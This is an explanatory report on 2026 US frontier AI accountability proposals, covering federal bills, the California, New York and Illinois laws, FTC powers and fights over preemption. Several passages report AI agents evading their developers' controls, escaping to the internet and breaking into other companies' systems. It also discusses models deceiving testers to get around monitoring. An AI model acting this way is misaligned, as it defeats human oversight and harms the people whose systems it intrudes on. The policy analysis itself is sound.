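# Federal transparency and accountability rules for US AI companies: the proposals of 2026, their prospects and their effect on state laws

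## What federal law asks of AI companies now, and how Congress could change it

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI companies to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents or allow outside audits. California, New York and Illinois have laws covering the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Several would create such duties nationally, and some of those would also displace the state laws.

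### Developers and deployers

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it, and a bank uses the model to screen loan applications. The laboratory is the developer. The bank is a deployer, which probably knows little about how the laboratory trained the model but chose to use it for screening. The laboratory is in the best position to find out before release whether the model can help someone design a pathogen. The bank has the applications and repayment records that would show whether the screening turns away sound applicants from one neighborhood.

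Banks that use AI to screen loan applicants are already covered by an older law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It forbids lenders to discriminate and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons, whether a person or a model did the screening. No equivalent federal law governs how AI developers train and test their models.

The laws and bills about catastrophic risk apply mostly to developers, and only to those of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In these texts, catastrophic risk means roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and industry rules, finds that the California and New York laws put duties on developers alone. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed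 in 2024, would also have put duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

Many companies are both. OpenAI trains models and also offers them to the public through a chatbot.

### What federal law already reaches

The broadest existing power belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bars "unfair or deceptive" business conduct, with no exemption for AI products. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), conduct is deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC has already used this power against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about how well their AI worked, as Sayyed (2026) notes in comments to the agency. A developer that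 conceals a known security weakness or advertises a safeguard that fails could face a similar case, according to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026).

Unfairness is harder to prove, because the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and the agency later vacated the order under his leadership. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes how far Ferguson's position has moved since. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had evaded the company's controls, reached the open internet and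 broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic then reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The FTC opened an investigation, and in October a spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Ferguson still thinks new laws should wait until consumer protection and product liability law have proved insufficient.

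The FTC's power over deception depends heavily on what a company has told people, so the agency has much less to prosecute when a laboratory publishes no safety plan than when it publishes a false one. The White House accord of September 2026 tests the reach of this power. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism, and the phrase "morally binding" is President Trump's. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments anyway. It may be able to, but only against the companies that volunteered, and only for what they chose to promise.

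Securities law requires more specific disclosures, though for the benefit of investors. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact. An incident that alarms security researchers but doesn't affect the company's finances doesn't trigger this deadline. A company selling shares must also describe its risks. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledges that the autonomy of the company's models could increase the potential for harm. Investors learn from such warnings that the danger exists, but not what the company's tests found.

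Other duties depend on the industry or the type of harm. Federal statutes require certain healthcare and financial companies to notify individuals or regulators when personal information leaks. There is no comprehensive federal breach law, although all 50 states have their own. The Justice Department could bring fraud or hacking charges, arguing that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its system's misconduct, but intent would be hard to prove. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, and the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee this fall that hacking laws apply poorly to autonomous agents. The government can also restrict who uses a model. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026, that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's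 Mythos and Fable models.

Suppose a developer finds in its own testing that a model misleads the testers to get around their monitoring. If no customer has lost money, no personal data has leaked and no investor has much reason to care, Merken and Scarcella conclude that the company may have no clear obligation to disclose the finding. None of these federal laws requires a general safety framework for frontier models or an outside audit of one.

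For a little over a year, the federal government required developers of the largest AI models to report to it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make them tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The reports were not public. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The state laws and the bills now before Congress still use its threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. A reporting duty set by statute would be harder to remove, since repealing it would take another act of Congress.

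### Four kinds of duty

Proposals to fill the gap draw on disclosure, incident reporting, outside checks, and liability or government orders. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft (bill text published for comment and not formally introduced), contained some version of each. It came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who are now promoting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws.

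A disclosure duty requires a developer to make information public. The draft would have required large developers to publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to review it every year. They would also have had to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Publication lets researchers compare companies' thresholds, gives employees a written rule to point to, and gives the FTC a statement to check against a company's conduct.

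But a company can meet a duty to publish its framework even if that framework is lax. The company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and writes up the results, and publishing alone does not make the model safer. If the law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones, careful lawyers will also advise them to promise little.

Incident reporting reveals facts that a company might prefer to keep private. The June draft gave developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, and 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident was broader than the state laws' because it did not require actual harm. But unlike those laws, it left out models that use deception to evade their developer's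 controls, so a developer whose model did this might have had nothing to report.

Outside audits reduce companies' ability to grade themselves, but only on the matters auditors are assigned to check. In a compliance audit, auditors check whether the developer follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass. The June draft went further. It would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The organization would have judged whether the company's efforts were adequate to the risk, as well as whether it complied with the law. It would have had access to unredacted documents, under security limits to protect trade secrets. Trump doubts that outsiders can do such work, telling reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard for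 anyone to "get into" them. But the accord he had just reached with the six companies relies on independent audits.

Some proposals would hold companies accountable through fines, court orders or private lawsuits. The draft set fines of up to $1 million per violation, counted each day as a separate violation, and let federal and state attorneys general ask courts for injunctions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers and deployers in federal court for harm their systems cause, while Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give some developers immunity if they met certain conditions. Another Senate proposal would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that they are doing so.

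One real disagreement is over how much to rely on liability. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, counts robust liability among the few things that would reduce the risks, together with regulation and an end to the race between developers. Ferguson would let existing law run its course first, and OpenAI already faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face breach. Courts can adapt a general standard to a technology that changes monthly, which a legislature cannot easily do. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for the worst harms that these bills contemplate. These limits are the main reason for reporting and outside checks, which give someone other than the company a chance to learn of a failure, judge it and force a correction while it is still small.

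### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or a court can find preemption implied when, for example, a company could not obey both laws at once. In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement arguing that state laws that lead companies to alter their models' outputs are "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. It singled out Colorado's AI law. As Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out, the statement is guidance rather than a rule, so a judge would still have to agree that a state law is preempted.

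A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from requiring more. For example, the June draft allowed developers 15 days to report an ordinary incident, and New York allows 72 hours. If the federal deadline were a floor, a developer would still have to report to New York within 72 hours. If it were a ceiling, it would override New York's deadline, and the developer could take the full 15 days.

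Preemption can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. The June draft would have barred them for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would have spared general laws and rules on how companies offer or use AI. Whether a state law survived would therefore have depended on whether it regulated development or deployment, and many state laws regulate both. Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law. A rule on how a company offers the chatbot to the public would probably stand, but a rule that forces the company to change how it trains or tests the model before release might not.

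Companies want one rule because they generally train a model once and sell it everywhere. Differing state definitions and deadlines create duplicate paperwork, and in practice the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. The White House makes a similar case against what it calls a patchwork. States answer that they acted when Congress did not, and that a weak federal standard they could not exceed would leave their residents with less protection than they have today. CSIS accepts that a national law would reduce fragmentation, but it sees the state bills as experiments in which the heaviest proposals failed and moderate ones became law, and it thinks Congress should build on those results.

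### The path of a bill

When a member of Congress introduces a bill, it receives a number beginning with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. It then goes to one or more committees, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills go no further, since a committee's chair does not have to schedule a hearing or vote. Several committees have jurisdiction over AI. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report in late November that disputes over jurisdiction were slowing the bipartisan effort.

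A simple majority can pass a bill on the House floor. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate open until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so nearly every major bill needs support from both parties. Some budget bills are exempt, but Senate rules keep most regulation out of them. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. As of the end of September, Trump opposed federal AI legislation.

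Few AI bills get far along this path. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list the law firm compiled in the summer, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours of notice, sexual images published without consent. By the summer, the Senate had passed a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House had passed a children's online safety package that included chatbot rules, along with bills to help small businesses use AI. The tracker lists most of the other bills as only introduced.

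Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text as soon as the next Congress begins, but the bill gets a new number and starts over in committee.

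## The California, New York and Illinois laws that federal bills copy

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then commissioned an expert report. The report came out in June 2025 and, according to CSIS, presented transparency as a way to advance research on the risks. SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill, became law in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

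California chose to require disclosure rather than restrict what models are allowed to do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state believed later policy would need the information.

### What the laws share

All three laws cover anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold of 10^26, along with those in the original training run. A company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and carries most of the duties.

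A large developer's main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. In New York and Illinois the framework must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with its reasons for the change.

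Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report needs only the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, plus a website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document that many laboratories already publish with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

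Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that has the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three states.

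| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for ordinary incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
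| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership filing | No | Every two years | Every year |

In each state the attorney general sues for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is. The New York and Illinois acts rule out private lawsuits for violations and attach the main penalties only to large developers. For example, a start-up with $60 million in revenue and a model over the threshold must report a critical safety incident in New York, but the act's penalty clause doesn't apply if it fails to do so.

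The fines are small for the companies that do face them. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Repeated or continuing violations could cost more, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws set no clear daily cap. A company that leaves its framework unpublished for a month might have committed one violation or thirty, depending on whether each day counts separately.

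### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the bill was then considerably tougher. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

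Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025, only after agreeing with legislators on changes. She complained that the bill was not specific enough about the large models it regulated, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the operative text of the December law. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

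The new text cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced the old test for a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the duties in the December law, with a published summary and a copy for the state's homeland security division. The amended act drops the audit and requires a developer only to disclose how far third parties were involved in its assessments. CSIS reports that mandatory outside evaluation had met fierce opposition.

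New York's law departs from California's in places. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which can start before a company has finished its inquiry, as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects, while Illinois requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A framework written in general terms could therefore satisfy Illinois law but not New York's. New York's law is also the only one of the three without whistleblower rules, which is a weakness because it relies on companies to report on themselves.

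A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the law. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar lead role in AI. The office will take incident reports from developers and the public. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it will also receive confidential summaries of what large developers have found about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It can pass reports to other agencies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Journalists and researchers cannot get the reports through public records requests, but an annual report will give anonymized totals starting in January 2028.

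A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50 percent, so most would have nobody to list, and a laboratory that goes public will tell the state much less about its owners than before. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. They also share the cost of running the state office.

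This is closer to a registration than a license, because the act gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete filing. The office can penalize missing or false filings at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, after a hearing and without going to court.

The office may adopt regulations to carry out the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The examples in the statute are information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and delivery of frameworks to the office. New York could therefore require noticeably more in 2027 than the act itself does, without another vote in the legislature. The clause is harder to read as permission to restore the audit, since audits go beyond reporting and publication.

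The office can also designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to New York's. A developer could then follow the federal rule and send copies to New York. No such federal rule exists yet.

**January 1, 2027.** The state's codified version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms the date. The December text would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. By New Year's Day a large developer with a frontier model in New York needs to have:

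- a framework on its website that covers all ten subjects in detail, and staff who are actually following it;
- a disclosure statement on file, and its share of the office's costs paid;
- a way to recognize a critical safety incident and get a report to the office within 72 hours;
- a schedule for sending in summaries of its internal-use assessments.

It should also review its public statements, because from that date the act prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework, unless the claims were reasonable and made in good faith. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a new model or substantially changes an old one.

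Companies that comply with SB 53 will already have much of this in place. The filings are the main new paperwork, and the shorter deadline for reporting incidents is probably the main operational change. The act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic AI research, as well as the state's Empire AI research consortium.

### Outside audits in Illinois, and Virginia's study

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York had both dropped this kind of outside check. California's legislature added an evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

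From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

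This is a compliance audit, and the act does not direct the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible. But an auditor with access to internal files can discover that a company skipped tests it had promised to run, which outsiders usually can't learn from a system card.

Illinois also has the most detailed whistleblower rules of the three states. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as engineers on unrelated product teams, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish the protected employees or silence them by contract when they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the act. They can report to the attorney general, the state emergency agency, federal authorities or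 a superior. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. California also requires notice to employees and an anonymous channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The Illinois act's ownership filing and whistleblower rules begin on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The act sets no later date for incident reporting or the basic transparency report, so these should also begin in 2027. If a federal law imposes equivalent incident reporting and outside audits, a company can declare that it will follow the federal law and count as complying with the Illinois act. Congress could thus give companies a single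 standard in Illinois without preempting the state law, as long as the federal standard was at least as strict on those two points.

Virginia considered going further than Illinois. Early versions of its SB 384 would have had the state license independent verification organizations to judge whether developers' safeguards are adequate. The version enacted in 2026 instead directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how such a system might develop. The caution is understandable, since a state that licenses verifiers must first decide what makes one competent, and there is little experience to draw on. So no state has tried the model that the June federal draft proposed for the whole country.

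### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, so all the evidence on compliance comes from California. The public record is thin because incident reports go to the state in confidence, and the first annual summary from California's emergency office is not due until 2027. Outsiders can examine only the published material. The most detailed dispute over compliance so far concerns OpenAI.

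In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which committed the company to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counts this as at least three violations.

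OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. Under that policy, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. That gap is serious because OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that same year.

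The Midas Project is an advocacy group, and no court or regulator has ruled on its complaint, but anyone can check the central fact by reading the system cards. A large developer's transparency report is supposed to summarize the assessments that its framework calls for. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness evaluations are those assessments under another name, which is plausible for cyber risk but much less so for loss of control. The case also supports the worry that such laws reward vague promises, because The Midas Project would have had little to complain about if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control.

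Incident reporting has worked less well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state concluded that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the law's definition, since the break-in caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. It would have counted as deception only if the agents had tricked OpenAI itself, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it.

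In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The closest California has come to enforcement so far is its pursuit of OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about deceptive safety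 claims and public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. California could use both legal theories against a reckless developer long before it passed SB 53. A suit of this kind can seek to hold a company responsible for the danger itself, which a fine for a missing document does not.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the most thorough guide to putting the law into practice. Ziosi had a dozen co-writers, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at California's emergency office. The report defends the basic design, in which companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government checks their claims. But it treats some basic questions as still open, including how detailed a framework must be and how the state should sort through incident reports. It also concludes that California must strengthen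 its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The case against these laws

Some critics think the laws are too burdensome. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state policies, which it criticizes as a group for excessive paperwork and unclear reporting requirements, among other things. But the burden on any single company looks modest. The demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the New York legislature noted in its findings that many developers had published safety frameworks before any state required it, though not all of their disclosures were consistent or sufficient.

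Duplication across states is a better objection, and it has some force because a developer must now track two incident deadlines, three reporting channels and two sets of ownership filings. But Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in these states anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states together make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). States could remove some of the remaining duplication without an act of Congress. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

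The computing threshold also draws criticism. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), warns that a threshold covering too many models burdens fairly harmless ones. Safety advocates worry more that, as training methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could be dangerous. California's law provides for regular recommendations on updating its definitions, but these help only if the legislature acts on them.

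The more damaging criticism is that the laws are too weak because they let companies write their own rules, punish them lightly for breaking those rules, and do not require a report until someone is hurt. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, now says that Newsom should have signed the first.

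Defenders answer that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. An October 2026 American Enterprise Institute report by John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie report likewise describes SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce the evidence needed to write stricter rules.

That is a good answer to the complaint about self-written rules, since a legislature that had fixed detailed safety tests in 2025 would probably be revising them already. But a law meant to gather evidence should capture the year's most instructive failure, and this one did not, because its drafters tied most reports to death, injury or catastrophic damage. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that they don't learn only from crashes. The state could fix the law without knowing how to make a model safe.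 It would have to define an incident to include an agent's escape into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone was hurt.

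## Attempts to stop state AI laws without federal duties in their place

In May 2025, while New York's legislature was still debating the RAISE Act, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have made such a law unenforceable for ten years. One clause would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without placing any duties on AI companies. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, as well as laws that make AI easier to deploy.

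### The moratorium and the defense bill

Supporters of the ban, which became known as the moratorium, put it in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate with fewer than 60 votes. But the rules for such bills exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a ban on enforcing state laws costs the Treasury nothing. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned it into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to suspend their AI laws.

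Forty attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against the House version. They argued that it would remove protections against deepfakes, scams and biased automated decisions when Congress had nothing to replace them. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected that it took away states' power to protect their residents.

At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz to cut the pause to five years. They also agreed to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided that those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any law about AI burdens it somewhat, so a company could have challenged the laws that the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal within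 about a day and moved to strike the whole clause. In the early hours of July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

That count overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed. But even the ban's supporters saw no point in voting for it with no federal rules attached.

Republican leaders tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to attach it to the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly supported the idea. Many of the same state officials and members of Congress objected, and the final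 defense bill, published in early December, left preemption out.

### Why the president cannot do it alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, a few days after the defense bill came out without the language he wanted. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It directs federal agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress writes a national standard. California had the most to lose because, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

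The order cannot cancel state laws. The Constitution ranks itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas set aside its own court procedures and comply with an international tribunal's judgment. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law through regulation, but only with power that Congress has given them.

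The executive order works indirectly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it directs four agencies to challenge the state laws and uses federal funding as leverage. Developers must still obey those laws unless a court or Congress intervenes, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised clients.

### What the order has produced

**Lawsuits.** The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up on January 9, 2026, and by March the task force had filed no suits, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

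On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a 2024 law that required developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about loans, jobs and school admissions. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups such as races, while permitting discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

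No judge decided whether that was right. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction. But Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking to pause the case's deadlines. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

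The administration can fairly count this as a win, though the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and xAI's complaint quoted similar doubts from five other leading Colorado Democrats, according to News From The States.

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the Justice Department's intervention might encourage private challenges to other state laws. The department has since backed xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. In August it filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A newer Justice Department task force has a different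 role, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, Dille reported in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified those it considered onerous and referred some to the task force. It missed the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and does not appear to have published the evaluation since. Some members of Congress suggested laws for it to include. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported on a letter in which Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy objected that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

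The delay matters because the order's main funding penalty and its instruction to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) both depend on the list.

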